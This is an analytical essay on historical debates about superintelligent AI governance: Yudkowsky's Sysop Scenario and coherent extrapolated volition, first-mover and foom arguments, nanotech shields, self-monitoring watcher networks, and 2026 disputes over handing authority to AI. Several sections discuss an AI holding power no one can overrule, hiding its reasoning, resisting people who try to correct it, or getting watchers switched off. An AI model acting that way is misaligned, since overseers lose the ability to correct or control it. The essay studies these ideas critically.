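Each of the roughly six billion people alive at the time would get an equal share, because a superintelligence with nanotechnology would not care how much money anyone had. Yudkowsky wanted to divide the Solar System only once, because uploaded people could copy themselves very quickly, and everyone would soon be poor if every copy received a new share. He suggested that anyone who created a new person should have to give that person a minimum amount of matter, energy or computing power to live on.

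In daily life the Sysop might be almost invisible. People could do anything they liked with their own matter, but someone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. People who stayed on Earth would keep their rights, and the Sysop would remain there too, to stop anyone from building a hell polis or forcibly absorbing others.

Yudkowsky insisted that programmers should not write the Sysop Scenario into the AI. He expected a Friendly AI to choose it only if the AI judged that it would turn out well for people. He treated "No one entity can be trusted with power" as a factual claim, and thought that if it were true, a Friendly AI would set up many independent civilizations instead. Members of the mailing lists still argued over the Sysop. His answer gave them only limited comfort, because someone who feared the Sysop had to trust the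 AI to weigh that fear fairly, and nobody would be strong enough to overrule the AI if it judged wrongly.

### Whose wishes the AI should serve

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky argued that most people who discussed the morals of AI were working on the wrong part of the problem. He thought that choosing something good for the AI to do was only moderately difficult, and that the hardest part was designing goals that would not accidentally wipe out humanity. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. Still, he thought he had a duty to describe what he would do if he solved the harder problems.

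Yudkowsky's proposal starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". Someone who knows that the diamond is in box B does not help Fred much by giving him box A.

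Finding Fred's volition means predicting what he would choose if he knew more, which Yudkowsky called "extrapolation". This is easy when Fred is choosing between two boxes but hard when the question is moral or political, and Yudkowsky used three rough measures of the difficulty.

| Measure | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | There is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow |
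| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | You would refuse a banana if you got one, and complain if you did not |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to you today | Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short |

Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to everyone. Yudkowsky defined it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster ...". The definition also supposes that we had "grown up farther together", because people's views change as they live with and talk to one another.

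The clause about being better people can exclude from a person's volition something he has decided to do. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he really hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow hatred. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

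"Coherence" is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60%. He also wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to forbid something than to require it. For example, if our distant descendants would probably attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive can understand, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecake that exists. If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory to extrapolate, he wanted the AI to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

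Yudkowsky partly changed his mind within two days of writing these rules and left both versions in the text. He now worried that rules requiring compromise would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He therefore aimed to build only an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what people would, on reflection, want to come next. The result might be another superintelligence, a legislature, a constitution or even an agoric order with no ruler.

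Some libertarians on the list asked why the AI should not simply follow each person's own volition. Yudkowsky replied that people could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back, because no individual's wishes could rewrite the rules for everybody. Any mistake in those rules would last forever. For example, a six-month-old has no wish to become a normal adult, so an AI that followed only the infant's own wishes might turn it into something its parents would find horrifying. Yudkowsky had once been a strict libertarian, but he was no longer sure that people should never affect one another without consent.

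Yudkowsky defended including all of humanity with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers. He asked what advice he would give them if they were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would tell them to consult everyone and to extrapolate far enough to correct their own errors, because they would refuse to adopt his values. They would give him the same advice, so he should follow it. If every project reasoned this way, none would have much reason to fight over which of them finished first. But rivals would have to believe that the leading project had built such a system, and he offered them no way to check.

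In Yudkowsky's most troubling case, 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and they might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent people. In 2001 he had expected a Sysop to prevent such a hell polis, but under the 2004 proposal a majority could permit it. He called this "a real possibility" and refused to rule it out in the code, because he thought programmers who wrote in their own bill of rights would be taking over the world. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

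### Why only the first AI might matter

In a 2008 chapter on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky explained why one project could determine the outcome for everyone. He defined a "first-mover effect" to mean that the fate of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the first mind to pass some threshold of intelligence, such as the point where each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to at least one more. His example of a first mover was *Homo sapiens*. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans and only slightly behind on an evolutionary timescale, but humans ended up with all the technology.

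An AI might need only a short lead because it could think much faster than humans. At a million times human speed, one week would give it about 19,000 years of thought. Yudkowsky imagined an AI using such a week to obtain its first nanotechnology, after which it could act on the physical world at its own speed.

He then sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one group defects. Giving up a technology worldwide usually requires such unanimity, and he thought it impossible. A majoritarian strategy needs most people to cooperate, for example by voting for a law that makes researchers publish their plans for keeping AI Friendly. It works only if the remaining few cannot cause a global catastrophe. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent and money. He wrote that raising $100 million is hard but far easier than changing politics across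 the world.

If there is a first-mover effect, a local strategy can work, because researchers have to get Friendly AI right only once, though they must do so on the first try and before anyone builds AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, and he argued that preparing for them was the safer choice. If no jump came, researchers could switch to a majoritarian strategy and still use what they had learned, but if they had prepared only for slow progress and a jump came, everyone might die.

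This understates the risks of preparing. Miller and his co-authors warned that a team openly trying to build the AI that will settle everyone's future gives its rivals a reason to hurry or to attack first. Preparing could then leave people worse off even if no jump ever came.

### The argument as a whole

Put together, Yudkowsky's writings from 2000 to 2008 yield an argument with eight premises:

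1. (Speed) An AI that can improve its own design may go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone can react.
2. (Power) It could soon turn its intelligence into control over the physical world.
3. (Power) The first AI to do this could stop later ones from arising or from causing harm.
4. (Power) Without such a guardian, a growing number of superintelligences would sooner or later include one that destroys the rest or torments people out of everyone's reach.
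5. (Goals) A powerful AI with carelessly chosen goals would probably kill everyone.
6. (Goals) Programmers can give an AI good goals that survive as it rewrites itself.
7. (Goals) An AI can work out what people would want on reflection, and people would agree on enough for it to act.
8. (Speed) A careful team can finish this work before a careless team builds a self-improving AI.

If all eight premises hold, the best plan is to make sure the first superintelligence is Friendly. The premises about power suggest that a singleton is likely, and perhaps necessary, but not that it will be good. Someone could accept those premises and still think that building a superintelligence would be a disaster because nobody knows how to give it good goals.

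The argument is also weaker if AI improves gradually, as Hanson argued it would from the economics of growth. Many projects would then reach each level at about the same time, and people could correct mistakes as they appeared. The goals of these many systems would still matter, but no single team would have to succeed on its first attempt.

### Can anyone choose goals for everyone?

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann doubt that anyone could settle what an AI should want, and this doubt applies directly to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. In their Foresight Institute chapter on AI, they add that new minds will make the problem harder. People evolved to love their children because this helped genes spread, but parents now love their children for their own sake. Things that specialized AIs pursue only as means could likewise become ends for them. The three writers warn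 against trying to "algorithmically aggregate people's preferences" to create an agent that gives people what they want, which is a fair description of coherent extrapolated volition. They see this approach as a new form of central planning.

Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should write a moral code into an AI. He mocked designers who had "Four Great Moral Principles" and no plan for discovering that one of them was wrong. His proposal needs people to agree after they have learned more and thought longer, rather than today, and at first only about what should replace the starting procedure. Whether they would agree is a factual question, but nobody knows how to answer it without building something close to the proposed system. Shutting the system down when people disagree would be safe only in a narrow sense, because the next project could still launch.

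Yudkowsky also had an answer to Popper's complaint that people ask who should rule before asking whether anyone must. He thought some central power was necessary because of the aggressor and the hell polis, and he said he would change his mind if someone showed that neither problem existed. He wanted to leave the question of who should rule to humanity. In a mailing-list post, he explained that if the system worked, humanity's wishes would themselves decide what code it ran, and he rejected the picture of an independent AI that tries to satisfy those wishes from outside.

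He admitted that this does not remove the programmers' influence, writing, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Somebody has to pick the first definition of volition, and different definitions might lead to different final results.

### What if the singleton goes bad?

Bostrom's warning that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it also applies to this plan. Nearly all of Yudkowsky's safeguards come before the system starts. He suggested that a tolerant and broad-minded person, the "Last Judge", might look at the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no. The programmers could switch the system off, but they must not steer it towards a result they liked. If the first design gave a terrible result, they could try another, up to about three times, because after that they would be picking the future that suited them.

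The Last Judge would have a very hard job, because any good future will contain something that shocks people today. Yudkowsky pointed out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including some of its best features. A judge might therefore reject a good outcome or excuse a bad one as moral progress. Yudkowsky thought the theory of Friendly AI might eventually show whether a judge was needed, but he did not claim to have that theory yet.

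Once the system was running permanently, it would have to correct itself. Yudkowsky expected it to look for choices that people would later regret and to change course in advance, but that helps only if the extrapolation is accurate. He also guessed that the system should not argue with people or even show its reasoning, because they needed to work out their own philosophies. Errors would then be very hard to detect, since people who disliked something the system did could not tell whether it had malfunctioned or had understood them better than they understood themselves. Bostrom's objection therefore still stands, and Yudkowsky's reply is essentially to be extremely careful before launch.

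### Would the careful team finish first?

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised a more practical problem in a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* by Yudkowsky (2008), a blog post about how Yudkowsky realized he was not ready to build an AI. Legg argued that researchers who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also argued that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win. He added that the Singularity Institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods.

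Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI was one whose designers had ruled out large areas of unstable designs from the start, and that no one could add Friendliness to a finished AI as a separate part. He also thought that researchers who watched their rivals would be tempted to cut corners, even though competition would not make the problem any easier. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, wrote that there was no point in finishing sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. A third replied to Legg that if he was right, "then we're all doomed".

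These replies explain why a careful team should not hurry, but they do not show that it would win. They also mark a large change in Yudkowsky's view. In 2001 he had predicted that making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of the AI, so careful teams would lose little time. He had also recognized that growing computing power worked against those teams, because it makes AI easier to build but does not make Friendliness easier. If computing power became so plentiful that researchers could evolve AIs by brute force, he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

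Legg's forecast has proved more accurate. By late 2026 several companies, including DeepMind, had built AI that could do much of a skilled programmer's work, but none had a method for giving an AI goals that would meet Yudkowsky's standard. MIRI no longer plans to build the first superintelligence. This is strong evidence against the idea that a careful team would finish first, but it doesn't weaken the warning about careless goals.

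### The question returns in November 2026

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, 2026, Mills (2026) wrote that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. She also listed public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026, he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In a 2024 essay, he had described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson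 told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei rejected the report the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its story. Amodei pointed to essays and interviews supporting democratic oversight, although The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the topic.

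His defence relied on distinguishing governing from doing tasks. As Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he opposed letting AI govern society but thought it often desirable to let AI drive a car or design a cancer drug. He also said it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself, which recalls Yudkowsky's controlled ascent. The distinction is clear for cars and drugs but much less clear for an AI that distributes a society's resources, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

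The Sysop Scenario also conflicts with Amodei's principle that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of "efficiency or security", because Yudkowsky argued for a Sysop mainly on grounds of security. Coherent extrapolated volition comes closer to Amodei's principle because it gives everyone a say. But it counts the votes that people would cast if they were wiser, and they might dislike the result today. Yudkowsky thought direct voting should wait until people had grown up enough for it. Few democrats would accept that as a legitimate process, especially since he had written in 2001 that a project in the middle of a hard takeoff might have to keep it secret to avoid a global panic.

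Other AI leaders objected to any handover. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover "terrible". According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. The leaders' public statements differed more than their products did, since all these companies were building systems that did more and more work without people.

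Many people in the industry expect a handover to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told an audience at Harvard that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. The employee did not prefer this, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Yudkowsky made the same comparison in 2004, writing that even a kind external god would be better than being dead. He hoped to avoid that choice by making the AI an expression of humanity's own wishes.

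On November 30, OpenAI proposed another way to avoid it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Yudkowsky had written in his 2008 chapter that AIs with capped abilities would not help unless they could defeat uncapped AIs or prevent anyone from building uncapped ones. By his reasoning, OpenAI's limits would protect people only if someone could enforce them on every developer in the world.

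## Whether safety from dangerous technology needs a central enforcer

Members of the Extropians list argued in 2001 about whether anything should enforce safety rules on the whole world. Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute defended Yudkowsky's idea of a Sysop, a superintelligence that would block harm done without consent. His main critic that August was Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford.

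### Sysop or total death

Atkins thought that every piece of matter must end up under someone's control. He did not want to spend his life guarding against everyone who could not be trusted with nanotechnology and AI. He wrote that one "Blight", Vinge's name for a malevolent superintelligence in a novel, would be enough to kill everybody. He expected this danger to grow as people gained new powers, so he asked, "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?"

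Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, answered that "stable states are dead states". He preferred a society in a "selforganised critical state", which would keep growing and changing. Disasters would happen, but countermeasures would emerge.

Sandberg's term comes from physics, where the usual example is a sandpile. If someone drops grains on a pile one at a time, its sides get steeper until any new grain may start a slide. Most slides are small, a few are large, and the pile keeps its general shape without anyone managing it. The comparison is less comforting than Sandberg wanted, because a slide can be as large as the pile itself. Similarly, a disaster could leave no survivors to learn from it.

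His self-organised society can tolerate some risk of extinction, as long as its defences improve faster than its weapons. Suppose the risk starts at 10% per century. If it stays there, humanity has about a 35% chance of lasting ten centuries, and its chances keep falling towards zero after that. If new countermeasures halve the risk each century, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%. Atkins expected weapons to improve faster than defences, but neither man had much evidence for his view.

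The best historical test is nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since 1945, even though no world government existed to prevent it. This supports Sandberg's view, but only nine states have nuclear weapons, and building them takes rare materials and large plants. Atkins replied that surviving nuclear weapons "so far" said little about a world in which six billion individuals had far greater powers. He called a completely hands-off attitude to the future extremely irresponsible.

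Atkins also explained what he meant by "stable" by comparing the Sysop to the US Constitution, which rules out certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. He admired the Constitution for its fixed limits, while Miller, Peterson and Duettmann later admired it for dividing power.

Hanson had already suggested a different answer to the danger of a violent AI in August 1996, writing in *Re: Thinking about the future...* that legal and military deterrence would be enough. In the worst case, people would hunt down the AI and kill it, and if that threat did not deter it, they might kill all its kin. This requires no new institution. But deterrence works only if the AI cares about its own survival or that of its kin, and if police and armies can defeat it, which they probably could not do against Atkins's Blight.

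### How much the enforcer would have to know

Sandberg saw the Sysop as the old idea of the enlightened despot in a science-fiction setting. Such a ruler needs accurate information about everybody's preferences, which no human ruler can have. This objection resembles Hayek's argument against central planning.

Sandberg thought a superintelligence would face the same problem, because it would have to handle about as much information as the whole of society. It would then be a large part of society itself, and would produce a lot of activity that also needed analysis. Whenever another system became more complex, the superintelligence would have to grow to keep ahead. Either it would limit everyone's growth, or society would end up inside a system that spent most of its resources monitoring itself.

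Atkins replied that the Sysop needed to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent thing in its territory. It would have to evaluate each new thing only once, because it would then have the "recipe" on file. If it could also copy itself to new places as its territory grew, he saw no reason for its complexity to explode. He expected a fairly stable background overhead, like electricity or government.

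Sandberg's objection is strongest against a ruler that tries to give people what they want. A police officer can stop a robbery without knowing what the victim planned to buy. The Sysop would likewise have a narrower job than a central planner, but it would still need to know a lot about people. For example, it could not tell a surgeon from an attacker without knowing whether the patient had agreed.

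Atkins's stored recipes would miss some dangers, because things that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, like household bleach and ammonia. A Sysop that had checked 1,000 devices one at a time would still have 499,500 pairs to consider, and far more groups of three. It could skip most of them, but its workload would grow faster than the number of new inventions. That workload might be manageable, but it would not be as stable as Atkins expected.

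### Threats that nobody can identify in advance

Sandberg also warned of a "Gödel-like trap", named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided. Sandberg thought that some threats were probably undecidable too, so that no finite amount of computing could determine whether they were dangerous. A Sysop would have to either let some of these threats through or ban everything it could not prove safe, which would confine people to a small part of what they might become.

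A program could check even numbers one after another and launch a weapon if it finds one above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. In 2001 mathematicians did not know whether such a number existed. Someone could watch the program run harmlessly for a million years and still not know whether it would launch the weapon the next day. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, and the same reasoning applies to whether a program will ever launch a weapon.

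Atkins asked for an example and said that the Sysop could simulate anything it ran into that was no bigger than itself. This misses the point, because a simulation shows only what the program has done so far. A better answer would have been that the Sysop need not predict whether the program would ever launch the weapon if it could block the launch when the program tried. This answer does not cover threats that the Sysop could not recognise or stop even as they happened, such as a physics experiment with an effect that nobody had imagined.

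Sandberg worried that a Sysop searching for dangers might come across such a threat, which might then wipe out people who would have survived if they had been freer and more dispersed. Atkins answered that the Sysop would warn everyone, and that a Friendly AI could drop the arrangement if it failed or a better one turned up.

The argument continued that December on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had started. In *Re: Sysop yet again*, Jeff Bone (2001) pointed out that a useful warning has to come early, which would take very detailed simulation, and that physics limits how accurate a simulation can be. He listed dangers from outside human society, such as a nearby supernova. He also cited an actuary's estimate that even without disease, ageing or violence, people would live only about 600 years on average before dying in an accident. Bone thought that eliminating risk was an impossible goal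 for an AI, and that reducing risk within a limited area was a much better one.

Atkins wrote that a Sysop would be worthwhile even if it prevented only 10% of bad events. Bone replied that safety always requires giving up some liberty, and pointed to what had happened to civil liberties in the three months since the September 11 attacks. He thought some superintelligence would inevitably take over, but he was more afraid that people would put security ahead of progress. Still, he called the Singularity Institute's plan the best available and said he was rooting for it.

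### "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked"

By December 2001, Yudkowsky had tired of defending the Sysop Scenario. On December 6, he answered Robert Bradbury, an Extropian who had contrasted a future in which everybody would evolve as fast as they chose with one in which people would depend on "overlord(s)" for favours. Yudkowsky wrote in capital letters that the scenario had nothing to do with the Singularity, the Singularity Institute or Friendly AI. He called it one possible outcome under certain assumptions and said he regretted its name. He ended the post, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked. Leave the Singularity blank."

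Yudkowsky's stated reason for that line was that he could not explain the Sysop scenario to a substantial minority of people, including "Extropian Elders", who kept imagining a tribal chief. He added that the scenario had never been a necessary part of describing the Singularity. The line on its own looks like a change of mind, but he did not say in the post that the argument for a Sysop was wrong. About six minutes later he sent the list a defence of the argument, which he had originally written on SL4 in reply to the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick.

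Broderick had suggested calling the Sysop a custodian or steward, among other names. In the forwarded defence, Yudkowsky objected that such words bring in human ideas of political authority. He argued that people rightly fear powerful human minds because humans like to interfere with one another, and he agreed that the plan would be partly nonsense and partly dangerous if the Sysop were a human mind. But he thought a superintelligence with no wish to boss people around could be as reliable as a law of physics. If it did not care about people's sex lives, he argued, those would be as private as if they took place beyond the reach of light from the Solar System.

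This is a good reply to Bradbury, since a Sysop that never refused would have no favours to grant. It is a weaker reply to someone who fears a mistake, because the Sysop's indifference, unlike gravity, would depend on engineers getting it right. Yudkowsky treated distrust of the Sysop mainly as an instinct left over from human evolution, but someone without that instinct could still ask how often complicated software works correctly on its first run.

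Yudkowsky also called the Sysop "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", since he still meant to leave the choice to the AI. He thought the scenario was useful only because it showed that war between superintelligences had at least one solution people could understand. Perhaps, for reasons nobody yet knew, everyone could safely have unrestricted technology, and no Sysop would be necessary.

Atkins likewise told SL4 that the institute "is not about building a Sysop". He said it was trying to build a mind with a low risk of becoming unfriendly, and that if this mind stayed Friendly, it would not become something whose risks outweighed its benefits. Bone found this tautological, and he had a point. If "Friendly" means choosing well, a Friendly AI will choose well by definition, but the definition doesn't show whether anyone can build one.

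### Rules without a mind

Gordon Worley, another participant in these discussions, proposed a version he called the Unix Scenario. Reality would have a rule against harming people without their consent, much as the Unix operating system prevents one user from deleting another's files. Root, which in Unix is the account with power over everything, would not be a conscious process.

Yudkowsky thought that people would accept this version more easily but that it was less plausible, and he did not explain why. One difficulty is that somebody would have to define harm and consent in advance, for every case. Consent is harder to specify than a file's owner and permissions, because a person may agree to something under pressure, misunderstand it, or change their mind halfway through. A mind could interpret such cases, but a fixed rule would handle them only as well as its designers had foreseen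 them. However, outsiders could inspect a fixed rule much more easily than a superintelligence's motives.

Yudkowsky asked what difference it made, except to human psychology, whether the protection came from a mind, a mindless rule or an altered law of physics. It would make none if they all worked perfectly, but they would fail in different ways. People might exploit a loophole in a mindless rule forever because nothing could notice and close it, while a mind with slightly wrong goals might work against everyone who tried to correct it.

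People close to Foresight had discussed something like Worley's idea years earlier, under the name "nanarchy". *Nanotechnology Glossary N* (2008) defines it as automatic law enforcement by nanomachines or robots "without any human control", and credits the definition to Mark S. Miller. He is therefore the most likely person to have coined the word, though a 2008 glossary doesn't prove it. The glossary credits a similar word, "nanarchist", to Eli Brandt in October 1991. That word meant almost the opposite, someone who gets around government control to use nanotechnology.

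Sandberg told Atkins that an article on nanarchy in *Extropy*, a transhumanist magazine edited by Max More, had already covered much of their argument. Atkins had not seen it and asked whether anyone had a link. Sandberg probably meant a forum on "Automated police & defense systems". Its contributors included Hanson, Drexler and Nick Szabo, who also wrote about smart contracts for the magazine. Reboil's wiki page *Extropy* lists the forum in issue 12, and Reboil's *Robin Hanson* dates it to 1994.

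Miller's paper in the same issue, *The Open Society and Its Media* (1994), blamed the failure of Marxist societies partly on their lack of open markets and open media. Someone with that view could still want automatic police, because a machine that only prevents violence does not plan people's lives. The difficulty is limiting the machine to that job. In a 1997 post, *Re: goo hue*, Sandberg defined "blue goo" as nanomachines that protect people from destructive nanomachines, and added that people might also use them for law enforcement.

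### Active shields and the leading coalition

Drexler had proposed a defence of this kind in *Engines of Creation*. He was worried about replicators, tiny machines that copy themselves and could spread faster than people could respond. His "active shield" would be a network of defensive nanomachines that worked somewhat like white blood cells, finding dangerous replicators and destroying them. He wanted it designed so that nobody could use it to attack.

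Drexler's plan for the shield began with a coalition of democracies rather than with every country. He wrote that the democracies together led the world in most areas of science and technology, and he wanted them to keep that lead. They could seal the first molecular assemblers inside tiny laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. Researchers could then study the technology without being able to take it out, and the coalition could use the time to develop shields.

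Drexler's plan resembles the Singularity Institute's. In both, a well-meaning group gets the decisive technology first and uses its lead to protect everyone else. Drexler's group would be a coalition of governments that voters can replace, and it would build a defence instead of a Friendly AI. But people outside the coalition would have no vote in it, and until the defence was ready they would have to trust it not to use its lead against them.

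### Watchers that watch one another

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann wanted a shield that required less trust. They first considered how much monitoring it would need. Inspectors can detect much of a nuclear weapons programme from space, but a few people in a small laboratory could prepare an attack with germs or nanomachines. Finding them would take about as much monitoring as a surveillance state does. The huge illegal drug trade operates in secret, which shows how far present monitoring falls short.

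Peterson and colleagues rejected top-down surveillance because it tends to lead to abuse. The writer David Brin had suggested letting citizens watch the authorities in return, which could limit abuse but would destroy privacy. Peterson and colleagues preferred a decentralised network of automatic monitors that would reveal nothing to any human unless someone crossed a line that people had agreed on beforehand.

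The US National Security Agency once tried a similar idea. ThinThread, a program started by senior official William Binney, kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to link them to serious crime. The agency cancelled it just before the September 11 attacks and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections. Peterson and colleagues present ThinThread as an early experiment with their approach, but it also illustrates the main danger, which is that an agency that controls its own monitors can later remove the safeguards.

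Peterson and colleagues' remedy is to have the monitors watch each other. The network of monitors would enforce rules against involuntary interactions and take immediate physical action against any monitor that malfunctioned. They write that it would maintain "an effective monopoly of force", which is nearly the same phrase political scientists use to define a state.

Suppose ten watchers guard the world, and seven must approve any use of force. Four bad watchers could block the network's defences. If each has a 5% chance of going bad independently, the chance that four or more go bad is about 0.1%. But if all ten run the same software, one flaw could corrupt them together, and the chance of failure could be as high as 5%. Peterson and colleagues want an open design that anyone can inspect, which makes such a flaw easier to find. Having several teams write the watchers' software separately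 would be safer still.

All parties would also have to switch the network on at the same time. Peterson and colleagues hoped to prepare for this by designing the network early, since engineers can simulate advanced nanotechnology long before they can build it. But once a design is finished, each side may fear that another will be able to build the system first and use its head start to attack, so each has a reason to attack first, even if nobody wants a war. Peterson and colleagues call this a "Hobbesian Trap" and admit that they "see no simple answer to this challenge."

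### Whether a shield is a singleton

A working shield would have the supremacy that Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires, because it would have to defeat every attack on itself, including attacks by its own watchers and by any coalition of outsiders. Otherwise it could not protect people from such a coalition.

A shield would less obviously control the main features of the world, which for Bostrom include taxes and territory. A shield that only blocked force would not collect taxes, but it would often have to decide who owned what. If two companies claimed the same asteroid, each would call the other's mining theft, and the shield would have to back one of them or stand aside while they fought. It would also need a policy on Yudkowsky's "hell polis", a sealed computer in which people are tortured. Watchers could free the victims only if they could look inside every computer, which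 would give them about as much reach as a Sysop.

Bostrom's definition also requires a single top agency, and whether the shield has one depends on who can change its rules. If the owners of the watchers can amend the rules by a vote, their voting body is the highest agency, and the result is a small world government. If nobody can amend them, the shield is closer to Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, which counts as a singleton only if its rules are detailed enough. A shield that stopped only nanotechnological weapons would not qualify, but one that enforced all the rules Peterson and colleagues wanted probably would, even though they called their approach decentralised.

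Such a shield would still differ from a Sysop because many parties would own it, agree on its rules and read its software before anyone turned it on. A single project would build the Friendly AI that might become a Sysop, and everyone else would have to trust that its goals were good. The shield's only purpose would also be to stop force, so an error in its rules would be less likely to lead to an attempt to remake the world.

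This difference shrinks as attackers become more intelligent. Fixed rules can stop a known type of weapon, but a superhuman attacker would look for a method the rules did not cover, such as persuading the watchers' owners to switch them off. To recognise such an attack, the watchers would need judgement close to the attacker's. They would then be superintelligent agents too, and their builders would have to solve much of the Friendly AI problem, although a few failures among ten watchers might be survivable.

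A shield would also take more time, because rival governments would have to negotiate its rules, inspect its software and install it around the world. They could not do this if an AI project went from human-level to far superhuman ability in a week, but they might if that took ten years.

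## How fast AI would improve, and whether in one place

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how quickly AI would go from human level to far beyond it on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. MIRI later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI suddenly improving itself to a level far above everything else.

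In a foom, AI improves both fast and locally, which people often treat as one claim. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, while "locally" means inside one project. He noted that most critics objected to the speed, whereas Hanson objected to the locality.

| | In one project | Across many projects |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Yudkowsky's foom | Hanson's new era of growth, or the distributed hard takeoff that Vinge had ranked first in 1998 |
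| **Slow** | One company gradually pulls away from the others | Technology continues much as it does now |

Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 10%. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that it was already worth thinking about.

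### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson began his case with economic history. He divided the human past into eras in which the economy grew at a roughly steady rate, separated by rare jumps to a much faster rate.

| Era | Began | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 2 million years ago | About 250,000 years |
| Farming | About 10,000 years ago | About 900 years |
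| Industry | About 200 years ago | About 15 years |
| Next era (forecast) | Probably within a century | A week to a month |

Farming sped up growth nearly 300-fold, and industry sped it up another 60-fold. Dividing the economy's 15-year doubling time by each factor gives a range of three weeks to three months, and Hanson's forecast was a little faster than that. He expected the transition to take a few years at most. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

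Hanson did not expect one group to capture this growth. The first farmers and the first factory owners did well, but other people copied them, and no single village or firm took over the world. In early life on Earth, by contrast, one form seems to have eliminated every rival. He attributed the change to useful information leaking much more easily, partly because people had come to share languages, standards and methods.

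Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was extending a trend past the point where its causes would change. Human engineers, whose brains ran at the same speed throughout, had produced the steady improvement of computer chips. He saw no reason for the old rate to hold if minds that think a million times faster took over the work. He also found it strange to predict the same doubling time whether the next big invention was a superintelligence or a series of pills that each added five points of IQ. Hanson answered that his forecast was an average over inventions he could not identify in advance.

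Hanson then tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the same history. Yudkowsky had written that progress speeds up most when something changes the process that does the inventing, citing sex, writing and science as examples. Hanson replied that farming and industry had sped up growth about as much as the arrival of humans had, and that writing could hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Yudkowsky said that his theory was about how fast a process finds good designs, and that population and output were poor measures of that speed.

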